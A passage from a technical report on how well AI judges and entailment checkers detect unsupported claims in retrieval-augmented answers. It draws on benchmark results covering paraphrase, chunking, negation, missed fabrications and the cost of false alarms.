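In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) applied a similar method to human-written summaries, which are a better stand-in for supported claims. They used 351 summaries of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, 260 of science fiction stories, and 100 answers drawn from computer science papers. GPT-4o rewrote each one in seven ways. Six judges scored every version sentence by sentence, and the researchers averaged the scores.

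The table gives the average scores for the legal summaries, where rewording had the largest effects. The judges use different scales, so the scores are best compared within each column.

| Version | MiniCheck (7 billion) | UniEval | AlignScore | SummaC-Conv | SummaC-ZS | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Synonyms | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
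| Paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Simpler sentences | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Less varied vocabulary | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Compression | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Added source sentence | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Equivalent negation | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore's average score from 0.52 to 0.38. SummaC-Conv's score fell by about a third, and BARTScore's fell by nearly half. Rewording alone can therefore lower the score these judges give a claim, even when its facts have not changed.

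In the other two domains, paraphrasing barely affected any of these three judges, but this offers limited reassurance because they had already given the original summaries very low scores. AlignScore's average for the science fiction summaries was 0.18 before paraphrasing and 0.16 after. At a cut-off of 0.5, a judge with scores like these would reject most of the summaries in either version.

No human judged the rewrites in this experiment, and Mujahid and colleagues report changes in scores, not verdicts. Neither study therefore gives a false-alarm rate for paraphrases.

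### Judges that hardly react to paraphrase

The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck is an exception. Its average score changed by at most 0.03 in each of the three domains when GPT-4o paraphrased, compressed or simplified a summary, swapped in synonyms, or reduced its vocabulary. Together with the GPT-4o-mini result, this counts against the claim that judges generally reject paraphrases because of their wording.

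The same MiniCheck model was one of the five judges that passed fewer supported claims at low overlap. If wording were the main cause, paraphrasing should have lowered its scores, but it did not. For this judge, harder inferences and doubtful labels probably explain much of the drop at low overlap.

That conclusion needs some caution because a human-written summary of a long judgment already uses different words from the judgment, so rewording it may not reduce the overlap much. Mujahid and colleagues did not report how much each rewrite changed the overlap. A more demanding test would start with sentences copied from the source, where a paraphrase can reduce the overlap from 1.00 to 0.06, as in the shop's case.

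Individual scores can also change without moving the average. If one summary rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and another falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the average is the same, but the second summary now fails at a cut-off of 0.5. When the researchers measured the size of each change regardless of direction, MiniCheck was still among the steadier judges on legal summaries, but it was among the three least steady on science fiction. The large changes after negation contribute to that ranking, but the steady averages alone can't rule out some false alarms caused by ordinary paraphrases.

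GPT-4o-mini had a different weakness when the source contradicted what it had probably learned in training. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it altered Wikipedia articles and compared its scores for two summaries of each, one supported by the altered text and one true in the real world but unsupported by the text. It gave the unsupported summary the higher score in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate. The effect is small, but it could matter to a shop with an unusual policy. A judge might mark down a correct answer because most shops do things differently, and wording the answer more like the policy might not help.

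### Synonyms, compression and negation

Different kinds of rewrite had quite different effects. Substituting synonyms did little harm to any judge in the legal test except BARTScore, which scores a summary by how likely a language model would be to write it from the source. An unusual synonym lowers that likelihood, and so the score, even if the meaning is the same.

AlignScore and SummaC-Conv performed worse on full paraphrases than on text with only synonyms substituted. A paraphrase can reorder clauses and change the grammar, so the judge has to match whole statements instead of individual words. In the shop's paraphrase, for example, the noun "delivery" becomes the verb "arrives", and "it" refers to the item.

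Compression lowered AlignScore's average in all three domains, from 0.52 to 0.42 on legal summaries and from 0.18 to 0.11 on science fiction. A shorter summary puts more facts into each sentence, and the evidence for them may be in different parts of the source. Simplification raised the scores of several judges. SummaC-ZS rose from 0.38 to 0.47 on the legal summaries, probably because each sentence then contained fewer facts to check.

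This suggests that word overlap is only part of what makes a rewrite hard for a judge. Equivalent negation is further evidence, because it can keep most of the original words. In Ramprasad and Wallace's experiment, one summary said that an author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day, and the rewrite said that the author did not realise the test was not on that day. Such rewrites often lowered the scores that UniEval and the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck gave. GPT-4o-mini was also somewhat sensitive to negation, but much less so.

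Other irrelevant wording can also change a score. Ramprasad and Wallace found that adding "The document discusses" to a claim about the memory of water raised the same MiniCheck model's score from 0.005 to 0.49. They chose this example because it was striking. On average, adding such phrases to a summary raised most of the specialised judges' scores by 0.10 to 0.15.

In the legal test, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from 0.84 to 0.40 after negation, by far its largest change, and UniEval fell from 0.82 to 0.39. These drops may overstate the models' errors, because many of the rewrites may not have kept their meaning. Mujahid and colleagues used a separate entailment model to compare the rewritten summaries with the originals. It classed 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, depending on the domain, compared with about 5% or less for every other kind of rewrite.

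The researchers argue that a sentence can look contradictory on its own when the negation is spread over the whole summary. The entailment model may also have trouble with negation, which would make it a poor check. But the example they print contains plain reversals of meaning. In the original, a type of neural network learns from observations of fluid dynamics, but in the rewrite these networks "do not learn from observations", so a judge would be right to mark it down.

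The two studies together suggest that negation is a weak point for trained judges, but the size of the drop in the legal test is not a good estimate of how serious that weakness is. Ordinary answers also tend to contain milder negations than these rewrites. The shop's paraphrase replaces "unused" with "have not used", which is much easier to follow than a double negative, and neither study tested that kind of change separately.

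### A judge that accepts near-copies and rejects summaries

The DeBERTa-based entailment checker in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026) shows that a judge can perform very badly when its task changes. The checker builds a graph of support and conflict links between claims and source sentences, and searches it for patterns that indicate an error, such as a claim with no supporting sentence.

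The graph matched a language model on RAGTruth answers but not on summaries. On 200 pairs of correct and incorrect summaries from HaluEval, it flagged 96% of the incorrect summaries and 92% of the correct ones, which accounts for its balanced accuracy of 52.2%:

½ × (8% of correct summaries passed + 96% of incorrect summaries flagged) ≈ 52%

The graph rejected nearly every summary, correct or incorrect, so its high recall on the incorrect ones doesn't show that it could tell the two apart.

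According to the paper, the entailment model treats summaries as unsupported because they paraphrase their sources. The model's scores on RAGTruth fit this explanation. Without the graph, it gave a median entailment score of 0.986 to claims that contained a marked error and 0.995 to claims from error-free answers. The model seems to have scored text too high when the wording stayed close to the source and too low when it moved away.

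However, the researchers did not reword the RAGTruth answers or bring the HaluEval summaries closer to their sources, so they did not test this explanation directly. The HaluEval summaries are also difficult for other reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a balanced accuracy of only 70.0% on them with the source and 68.9% without it. The paper suggests that the model could not use such long documents effectively. Length may have hurt the graph as well, but its fall to near chance suggests another problem.

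Developers should be careful about assuming that an entailment model will work well on RAG answers because it did well on text that stays close to its source. An assistant that writes to customers in plain English may produce answers more like the summaries.

### Claims whose evidence is in two chunks

A judge can also reject a supported claim because it never sees all the evidence at once. Suppose the shop's program compares each claim with one passage at a time and keeps the highest score. The assistant writes:

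> Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery if the item is unused, and refunds usually arrive within five days.

This claim is almost a copy of the two passages, with 17 of its 19 word pairs (0.89) occurring in one or the other. But neither passage mentions both returns and refunds, so a careful judge should reject the whole claim against each, and even the highest score will be low. The program around the judge causes this false alarm by scoring the claim against each passage separately, not the claim's wording.

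Godbole and Jia measured the effect with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which can read long documents whole. They ran it on whole documents and on the same documents cut into chunks of about 500 words. The table shows the share of supported claims that the model judged supported on some of the datasets, counting only documents long enough to need cutting.

| Dataset | Whole document | In chunks |
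|---|---|---|
| WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) | 84.4% | 63.3% |
| RAGTruth, business descriptions | 80.9% | 71.5% |
| RAGTruth, CNN summaries | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| LFQA (long answers to questions) | 94.3% | 92.0% |
| RAGTruth, answers to questions | 86.0% | 84.8% |

On WiCE, cutting the documents raised false alarms from 15.6% to 36.7% of supported claims. The effect was much smaller on question answering, the task most like ordinary RAG. Misses fell or stayed the same on all five datasets, so balanced accuracy understates the harm.

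To find the claims most at risk, the researchers subtracted a claim's overlap with its best single chunk from its overlap with the whole document. For the shop's combined claim, the best passage contains 12 of the 19 word pairs:

17/19 − 12/19 = 0.89 − 0.63 = 0.26

A result above zero means that no single chunk contains all the word pairs the claim shares with the document. For these claims, splitting the document into chunks changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 datasets. It changed the verdict in the other direction less than 5% of the time. The measure can overlook a heavily paraphrased claim, because such a claim has little word-pair overlap to lose.

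Missing context affected the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck's scores far more than paraphrase did. In the main test, Mujahid and colleagues gave it whole legal judgments, and its average score was 0.84. The average was 0.47 when they gave it only single sentences from the judgments, and 0.60 when they added the two sentences on either side. Paraphrasing the summaries changed the main test's average by only 0.01.

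Splitting the shop's sentence at "and" would let the judge check each half against its own passage. Splitting wouldn't work for the earlier claim that verified new users can request seven extra days, because the judge has to read both passages together to check it.

### Direct evidence from RAG in 2026

A limited search found no 2026 studies that measure how often small prompted judges reject correct paraphrases in RAG. The overlap bins include answers from RAG systems, but the small judges in that study were all trained checkers. The prompted judge in the rewrite experiments was GPT-4o-mini, and it judged summaries. Developers can't assume that a prompted general model with 4 billion parameters will be as steady as GPT-4o-mini or the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck.

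Some developers try to prevent this error through the judge's prompt. In *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of tests for language-model judges, the prompt states that "paraphrases and reasonable summaries of supported content count as grounded", and it also accepts reasonable inferences from several statements together. The precaution is sensible, but it doesn't show how often a judge would make the error without the instruction, or how often it still does with it.

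*Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one false alarm by a language-model judge. The question, in German, was about a species of dragon that lives in mountains along a fictional coast. The RAG system gave the right answer, "Westwinddrache", and quoted the source sentence that supported it. A human reviewer gave the answer a score of 4, but the judge gave it 1, the lowest possible score. The paper suggests that the judge may have mistaken the sentence introducing the quotation for a contradiction. Low word overlap is an unlikely cause, because the answer repeated much of the source's wording.

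## Fabrications judged supported

A fabrication that the judge passes draws no attention, whereas a correct answer that it rejects is flagged, and someone may look into it. The judge passed the shop's fabricated "purchase" sentence, and a customer who trusted it could give up on a return that the shop would still have accepted.

### Five kinds of missed fabrication

The table gives an example of each kind, with its word overlap measured against the shop's two passages on returns and refunds.

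| Kind | Example | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A changed number, date or name in copied text | Returns are accepted within 60 days of delivery if the item is unused. | 0.83 |
| A dropped condition or hedge | Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery. | 1.00 |
| A true half joined to an invented half | Returns are accepted within 30 days of delivery, and return postage is free. | 0.58 |
| A fluent statement on the right topic that no passage makes | The shop inspects every returned item before it issues a refund. | 0.00 |
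| A true statement that is absent from the source | Shoppers in the UK can cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery. | 0.15 |

The dropped-condition example has perfect overlap because cutting off the end of a copied sentence leaves every remaining word pair intact. The last two examples share almost no word pairs with the source, so if a judge passes them, it must be for some reason other than overlap.

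Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, focus on the first kind. They argue that factual errors in RAG answers are mostly wrong names, dates and quantities, and that an invented one can look supported because the words around it match a retrieved passage. Their method checks each name, number and noun phrase against the evidence separately. This suits the 60-day sentence but would probably do little about the dropped condition, because every remaining phrase has a match in the source.

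Some developers instruct their judges to reject the fourth kind. The instructions in *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026), a paper on AI agent memory, classify a claim as unsupported if it is "merely plausible or thematically consistent".

### Dropped hedges and filled gaps

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) measured something close to the second and fourth kinds. He wrote 30 cases in which a user asks a three-part question and the reference material covers one, two or all three parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) answered each question five times.

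When prompted to use only the material, the models rarely added new facts. Most of the remaining errors overstated the material. "Most programmes require 6.5" became a statement that the score needed is 6.5, and "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" became "you need explicit consent".

The measured rate of these errors depended heavily on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged an added or strengthened claim in 2% of its own answers to the covered parts and 8% of Llama's. When Mohammadi had Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, judge the same answers, the figures rose to 17% and 19%.

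The gap was smaller for plausible claims about parts that the material didn't cover. Without the instruction to use only the material, Haiku's answers made such claims on 71% of uncovered parts according to the Haiku judge and 85% according to the Sonnet judge. For Llama's answers, the figures were 90% and 93%.

Some of the stronger judge's extra flags may be wrong. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts by hand and agreed with Haiku on 20 and Sonnet on 22. When he reread his disagreements with Haiku, he found three strengthened claims that Haiku had missed and three close paraphrases that he had wrongly flagged. These numbers are rough because he was the only labeller and had also written the rules, but they suggest that people also have trouble deciding when a rewording has become a stronger claim.

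### Eval-Pair Matrix: altering the passages

To get realistic errors of the first kind, a researcher can alter the source instead of the answer. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, did this in four steps:

1. They took questions and passages from an existing dataset, GaRAGe. A language model chose one fact that the answer depended on and rewrote every passage that stated it.
2. Automatic checks confirmed, among other things, that the original fact no longer appeared in the altered passages. Of 300 records, 275 passed all the checks, and the main results use only those.
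3. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered the questions from the altered passages.
4. The same three models judged every answer against the original passages, without being told what had changed.

One passage said that attendance at women's professional basketball games in the US had risen by 48% in the season of Caitlin Clark's debut. GPT-5.4 read an altered version that said 35% and repeated that figure in its answer. The judges saw the original passage, which contradicted the answer. Because GPT-5.4 wrote the whole answer in the normal way, the error came without the traces that editing a finished answer might leave.

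About half of the answers adopted the altered fact. The table shows how often the judges flagged each type of answer as containing an error.

| What the answer did | Verdicts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the altered fact | 1,212 | 84.6% |
| Gave both the original and the altered fact | 132 | 66.7% |
| Gave the original fact | 42 | 0% |
| Pointed out that the passages conflicted | 51 | 90.2% |
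| Refused, or said the evidence was insufficient | 376 | 34.6% |
| Was off the point or unusable | 606 | 4.1% |

(The counts leave out 30 verdicts on answers whose automatic labels didn't fit together, and a few on answers with no label.)

Three large, recent models therefore missed about 15% of the plain cases, even though each answer depended on the altered fact. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, catching 85% to 91% of altered facts depending on which model had written the answer. The other two caught 78% to 86%. The judges were not noticeably more lenient towards their own answers. On the same answer, a judge was 0.5 percentage points less likely to catch an altered fact if it had written the answer (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more).

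When an answer gave both the correct figure and a wrong one, the judges missed a third of the errors. Only 45 answers did this, so the interval for the share caught is wide (54.5% to 78.8%). The judges may stop checking once they find the correct figure, which would also explain why they miss errors when a true half is joined to an invented half, but Selvam and Ghosh did not test this.

The judges usually flagged altered facts for the right reason. Across all 300 records, the passage they cited was an altered one at least 94% of the time.

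One person also reviewed nine of the apparent misses, none of which came from answers that gave both versions of the fact. Six were real misses. In the other three, the answer had not adopted the altered fact, so the true share of altered facts caught may be a little above 84.6%.

The test included no small judges. Its miss rate is a reasonable guide to how often a good large judge misses this kind of error, but a model with 4 billion parameters could miss considerably more.

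### Why the 25 reviewed flags don't give a false-alarm rate

The judges also flagged answers that had avoided the altered fact, in 209 verdicts. All of these counted as false alarms under the automatic labels, which recorded only whether the answer had adopted the altered fact, whereas the judges checked for any error. The reviewer read 25 of them and found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases the answer contained a different error, in two it had adopted the altered fact after all, and one case was unclear.

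One question was about how recent changes at the SEC, the US securities regulator, had affected the reporting of operating leases. GPT-5.4's answer avoided the altered fact, but Grok 4.3 was still right to flag it, because the answer credited the SEC changes with the effects of an accounting standard that the passages attribute to a different body, the FASB.

This review doesn't show that the judges raise no false alarms. A false-alarm rate is the share of supported answers that get flagged, but the reviewer started from flagged answers. The sample also can't give a reliable estimate of how many flags were wrong, because Selvam and Ghosh capped the number of cases from each type of answer. Refusals were 8 of the 25 reviewed flags but 130 of the full 209. Even in a random sample of 25, finding no wrong flags would be compatible with a true share of up to about 12% (3 divided by 25).

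The reviewer was also strict about what the passages supported, and a more lenient reviewer might have rejected some of the flags. Selvam and Ghosh present the review as a way to find out why the judges flagged these answers, and it works well for that.

The test provides little evidence on correct paraphrases because the generators read altered passages and so produced few ordinary supported answers. The clearest examples are the 14 answers that gave the original fact. The judges flagged none of them in 42 verdicts.

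### Small judges and increasingly wrong answers

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges, including four small ones, on increasingly severe errors. The test used 100 questions with roughly paragraph-long answers from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each answer and then changed it in four stages, altering more facts each time. In one example, the first change moved the adoption of the US Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August 1776. The next moved the year to 1781, and in the last version the colonies had been under "Spanish rule".

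Each judge compared every version with the correct reference answer and gave it a score from 1 to 5. The researchers also tested methods that split the answers into claims and check each one. The table shows Kendall's tau, which is −1 if a version with more errors always gets a lower score and 0 if the scores have no relation to the number of errors.

| Method | Model | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
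| Score for the whole answer | Gemma 3 (4 billion) | −0.79 |
| | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | −0.72 |
| | Prometheus 2 (7 billion) | −0.70 |
| | Phi-4 (14 billion) | −0.81 |
| | Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion) | −0.76 |
| | Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | −0.86 |
| Separate check of each claim | Gemma 3 (12 billion) with an entailment model | −0.96 |
| | Llama 3.3 (70 billion) with an entailment model | −0.94 |
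| | GPT-4o-mini with *Ragas* | −0.95 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of −0.79 means Gemma 3 put about nine in ten pairs in the right order. It did about as well as a model more than three times its size.

Checking claims separately worked better with every model tested, but the comparison favours that method. Its score reflects the share of claims that are correct, which should fall each time the researchers alter another group of facts. A whole-number score from 1 to 5 is coarser, so it produces more ties. The result is weak evidence that splitting an answer helps a judge catch a single wrong date.

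A judge that ranks answers well can also miss fabrications. It could rank all five versions correctly and still give the one with a single wrong date 4 out of 5, which many programs would count as a pass. Some of the errors may be easier to spot than they look. After the adoption date is changed to 5 August, the answer still says that Congress had voted for independence "two days earlier, on July 2", so a careful reader could see that something was wrong without the reference.

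The study is also limited as evidence about RAG. The judges compared answers with a reference answer of similar length, so they didn't have to find the relevant sentence in several passages. Gharsallah and colleagues published this version in 2026, but the experiments are unchanged from a 2025 workshop paper, and newer small models may do better.

### When the judge's own knowledge overrides the source

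A judge has usually learned many of the same facts as the generator. If both have learned that shops count the returns period from the date of purchase, the judge may pass the "purchase" sentence for the same reason the generator wrote it. The judge would then be least reliable on the errors the generator is most likely to make.

Ramprasad and Wallace saw this kind of influence in their test with altered Wikipedia articles, where GPT-4o-mini preferred the unsupported claim in 3.1% of cases, up from 0.2%.

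The effect on verdicts could be larger than 3.1%, because that figure includes only pairs whose order reversed. The average gap between the two scores also narrowed. If a judge gives the supported claim 0.9 and the unsupported one 0.6, it ranks them correctly but still passes both at a cut-off of 0.5.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects with a different design. They gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A judge that follows the new reference should accept a candidate that repeats it (rejecting it corresponds to a false alarm) and reject one that gives the real-world answer (accepting it corresponds to a miss).

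The table shows both errors when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The general questions come from Google searches and the science questions from the SciQ dataset.

| Judge | False alarms, general | Misses, general | False alarms, science | Misses, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 46% | 5% | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3, reasoning version (4 billion) | 4% | 29% | 7% | 76% |
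| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 50% | 1% | 82% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 43% | 28% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 8% | 86% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 7% | 1% | 8% |

With the original references, Llama 3.1 missed 8% of wrong answers to the general questions and 16% of wrong answers to the science questions. Every other rate in the table was below 6%.

The judges' own knowledge seems to be responsible. For questions where a judge's own answer differed from the reference, the researchers also used the judge's answer as the replacement, and accuracy was nearly the same as with the original reference. In a sample of 50 cases where GPT-4o got the verdict right at first but wrong when asked to reason beforehand, its written reasoning always relied on outside knowledge. For example, it rejected Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, although the reference gave that answer, because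 the real answer is Shere Khan.

That example is absurd, and a judge may dismiss a strange reference more easily than a realistic one. When the replacement was wrong but plausible, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 without reasoning raised false alarms on only 5% of the general questions, though its misses rose to 11%. A RAG judge also reads whole passages, which may be harder to ignore than a single name. The table's percentages are probably far too high for an ordinary help page, but a policy that differs from common practice could cause a milder version of the problem.

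Some judges follow instructions to pass true statements that are missing from the source. The prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for generating tests of business question-answering, tells the judge to mark "common knowledge or trivially true statements" as supported. The UK cancellation right might pass under that rule. A customer would then have a correct statement of the law but might mistake it for the shop's own policy.

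The benchmark in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) uses short written briefs about places and has a separate category, "recall", for outside knowledge that is correct or reasonably defensible. If an answer correctly names a neighbourhood that the brief doesn't mention, that counts as recall, while an invented detail counts as hallucination. A deployer can then decide whether to allow recall.

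### FaithBench and FaithJudge: cases on which detectors disagree

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) also separated true additions from harmful ones. The researchers collected summaries by ten language models and kept articles whose summaries five automatic detectors had often disagreed about. Human annotators labelled the unsupported parts as "unwanted", "questionable" or "benign", which meant absent from the source but acceptable to a reader because it is true or reasonable.

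Twelve detectors had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58% on these summaries. Five of them had been used to select the summaries, which partly explains their low scores, since at least one detector must be wrong whenever they disagree. But three MiniCheck models that were not used in the selection scored only 50% to 55%. The summaries were chosen to be hard, so these scores are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary answers.

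Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, introduced a successor called FaithJudge. Before judging a summary, the model sees other summaries of the same article with the errors that people marked in them. On the unwanted and fully consistent summaries, the balanced accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B rose to 71.9%, from 53% to 58% with three ordinary prompts. Llama 3.1 8B didn't improve on its best ordinary prompt. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort, rose from at most 68.8% to 84.0%. Its verdicts break down like this:

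| Human label | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 |
| Benign | 50 | 34 |
| Consistent | 176 | 27 |

Even with these examples, o3-mini missed 19% of the unwanted summaries. It also passed 60% of the benign ones, which count as misses under a strict definition of groundedness. Bao and colleagues found low agreement on what counted as benign, so those human labels are less certain.

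FaithJudge needs human labels for other texts based on the same source, so it is useful for comparing generators on a fixed set of articles. A shop could use it only for questions where people had labeled earlier answers.

### Whether misses and false alarms share a cause

A judge that relies on shared words should reject paraphrases and pass fabrications that reuse the source's wording. The judges that Godbole and Jia tested showed both tendencies. But reliance on shared words can't explain why a judge would pass a claim about inspecting returned items, which shares no word pairs with the passages.

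Relying on its own knowledge can also lead a judge to make both errors. The evidence for this is stronger because Lee and colleagues changed the reference but not the question or candidate answers. But the balance of errors varied greatly between judges. On the science questions, the ordinary version of Qwen3 mostly made false alarms, while the reasoning version mostly made misses. A developer who measured only one type of error could easily choose the wrong version.

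Instructions can also change which kind of error a model makes. Mohammadi ran the *Ragas* faithfulness check on 20 responses using Claude Haiku 4.5, the same model that had missed strengthened claims under his own instructions. It flagged something as unsupported in all 20, including five he considered clean, because it counted advice, simple arithmetic and statements like "I don't have that information" as unsupported. The sample is small, but the model was the same, so the difference must come largely from the procedure.

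Other causes produce only one of the errors. Evidence split between chunks mainly causes false alarms, while overlooking a changed figure causes a miss. Selvam and Ghosh's results fit the second pattern, since their judges missed about 15% of the altered facts but flagged none of the answers that gave the original fact. The study by Gharsallah and colleagues can't separate the two errors, because scoring a correct paraphrase too low and scoring a wrong answer too high both weaken the same correlation.

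When Tamber and colleagues gave FaithJudge more labelled examples, it caught noticeably more of the fabrications, while the share of consistent summaries it passed fell only slightly. Leniency alone therefore doesn't explain the misses, because if it did, catching more fabrications would have meant many more false alarms.

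## What judge errors do to the systems that rely on them

A shop could use its judge to block answers, delete claims, compare two generators or train a new one. The same error rates have different consequences in each case.

### How much a flag is worth

The counts that Mulakkayala and colleagues published for their 32-billion-parameter verifier are enough for a worked example. At a cut-off of 0.5, its verdicts on the 6,921 RAGTruth claims compare with the human labels like this:

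| | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported claims (5,715)** | 4,166 | 1,549 |
| **Unsupported claims (1,206)** | 171 | 1,035 |

The verifier flagged 85.8% of the unsupported claims but also 27.1% of the supported ones. Because there were nearly five times as many supported claims, most of its flags were false alarms, and precision was only 40.1%.

With p as the share of claims that are unsupported, r as the judge's recall and f as its false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

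precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

In this test, p was 17.4%. If only 5% of claims were unsupported and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, precision would be:

(0.858 × 0.05) / (0.858 × 0.05 + 0.271 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Share of claims unsupported | Correct flags per 1,000 claims | False alarms per 1,000 claims | Precision | Unsupported share of passed claims |
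|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 429 | 136 | 76% | 16% |
| 17.4% | 150 | 224 | 40% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 43 | 257 | 14% | 1.0% |
| 1.5% | 13 | 267 | 5% | 0.3% |

The last row matches the GPT-5 legal system that Das and colleagues tested. With a generator that good, about 19 of every 20 flags from this verifier would be wrong. Improving the generator therefore makes the flags less reliable, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

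If 5% of claims are unsupported, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 27.1% to about 4.5% for half the flags to be correct. Lowering the cut-off to 0.10 would raise precision only to about 18%, and the verifier would miss 21% of the unsupported claims instead of 14%.

A pass from the verifier is more informative than a flag here. When 5% of all claims are unsupported, only 1% of the claims it passes are unsupported, so it could still help decide which claims people don't need to check.

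These calculations assume that the error rates don't change with the share of unsupported claims, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Another model had already flagged every answer in this test, so the supported claims may have looked unusually suspicious, and the verifier might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary answers. Some of the 1,549 false alarms are probably real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed. But even if a third of them were, precision would rise only to about 19% when 5% of claims are unsupported.

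### How errors add up over an answer

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but most answers contain several claims. If an answer has ten supported claims and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A shop that showed customers an answer only if every claim passed would block 40% of its fully correct ten-claim answers. At 18 claims, the average for the GPT-5 legal system, it would block 60%.

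Real errors are probably not independent, because a judge that has trouble with one passage may reject every claim based on it. This concentrates the false alarms in fewer answers, so for a given false-alarm rate, the 40% is more likely to be too high than too low.

Now suppose that one of the ten claims is a fabrication and that the judge misses 30% of fabrications. It will flag something in 81% of such answers:

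1 − 0.30 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.81

But it flags the fabrication in only 70% of them. In the other 11%, it passes the fabrication and flags at least one correct claim. A program that blocks whole answers would stop these too, by luck, but one that deletes flagged claims would remove correct information and leave the fabrication in place.

Blocking whole answers also blocks many good ones. If a fifth of the shop's answers contained one fabrication each, then in every 1,000 answers the judge would flag about 162 of the 200 bad ones and 321 of the 800 good ones, so two-thirds of the blocked answers would have been fine.

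### Letting the verdicts edit the answers

Mulakkayala and colleagues tested what happens when a program acts automatically on a judge's verdicts. They began with a small judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. It read 2,700 RAGTruth answers and flagged 916, of which 740 contained a marked error and 176 did not. It missed another 203 answers with errors, so the program never tried to repair them. The model came from the best of five training runs, one of which produced no usable output, so a typical run would probably have flagged answers less accurately.

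A splitter then divided the 916 answers into 7,926 claims, and the larger verifier sent 3,014 of them for repair. The researchers compared three ways of repairing a claim:

| Repair | What the program did | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removed the claim | 62.0% |
| Source text | Replaced the claim with the source fragment that shared the most words, or deleted it if the replacement failed a check | 71.6% |
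| Rewriting | Had Qwen2.5 7B rewrite the claim, and fell back on source text and then deletion | 79.3% |

Deletion kept 64.3% of the text on average, and rewriting kept 80.1%.

The first model wrongly flagged 176 of the 1,757 answers in the test set that the annotators had marked as clean. The program edited 83.5% of those 176, or about 147 answers, which is 8% of all the clean answers. It did not edit the other 1,581 because the first model had correctly left them alone.

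When deletion edited a clean answer, it removed an average of 2.7 claims. Mulakkayala and colleagues could not tell how many of these edits harmed sound answers and how many removed errors that the annotators had missed.

The effect of the cut-off also varied widely by task. The verifier sent 49.6% of question-answering claims for repair, but only 34.3% of summary claims. The median support score was 0.97 for summary claims and 0.56, only just above the cut-off, for question-answering claims. Question answering is the task closest to the shop's.

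Some repairs worked well. One answer told the user to scroll to the "Default browser section", and the rewrite corrected this to "Web browser section", as in the source. But when another answer described a restaurant's ambiance as classy and casual, the program replaced the claim with a sentence saying that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming", and this counted as a success on the measure of text kept.

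The researchers then had three large models judge the repaired answers. All three found fewer answers with unsupported content after every kind of repair, and all three ranked deletion first and rewriting last. But they disagreed widely about how much each repair had helped:

| Judge | Answers still judged unsupported after rewriting | Reduction from rewriting | Reduction from deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
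| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 65.2% | 28.4 points | 39.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 70.5% | 20.9 points | 26.1 points |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 97.7% | 1.5 points | 4.3 points |

A developer would conclude that rewriting worked fairly well if Qwen2.5 were the only judge, but that it did almost nothing if Gemma 2 were. Before any repair, the three judges found unsupported content in 74% to 98% of the 176 clean answers. These answers are a hard sample because one model had already misjudged them, but Gemma 2 rejected nearly every answer regardless of its label.

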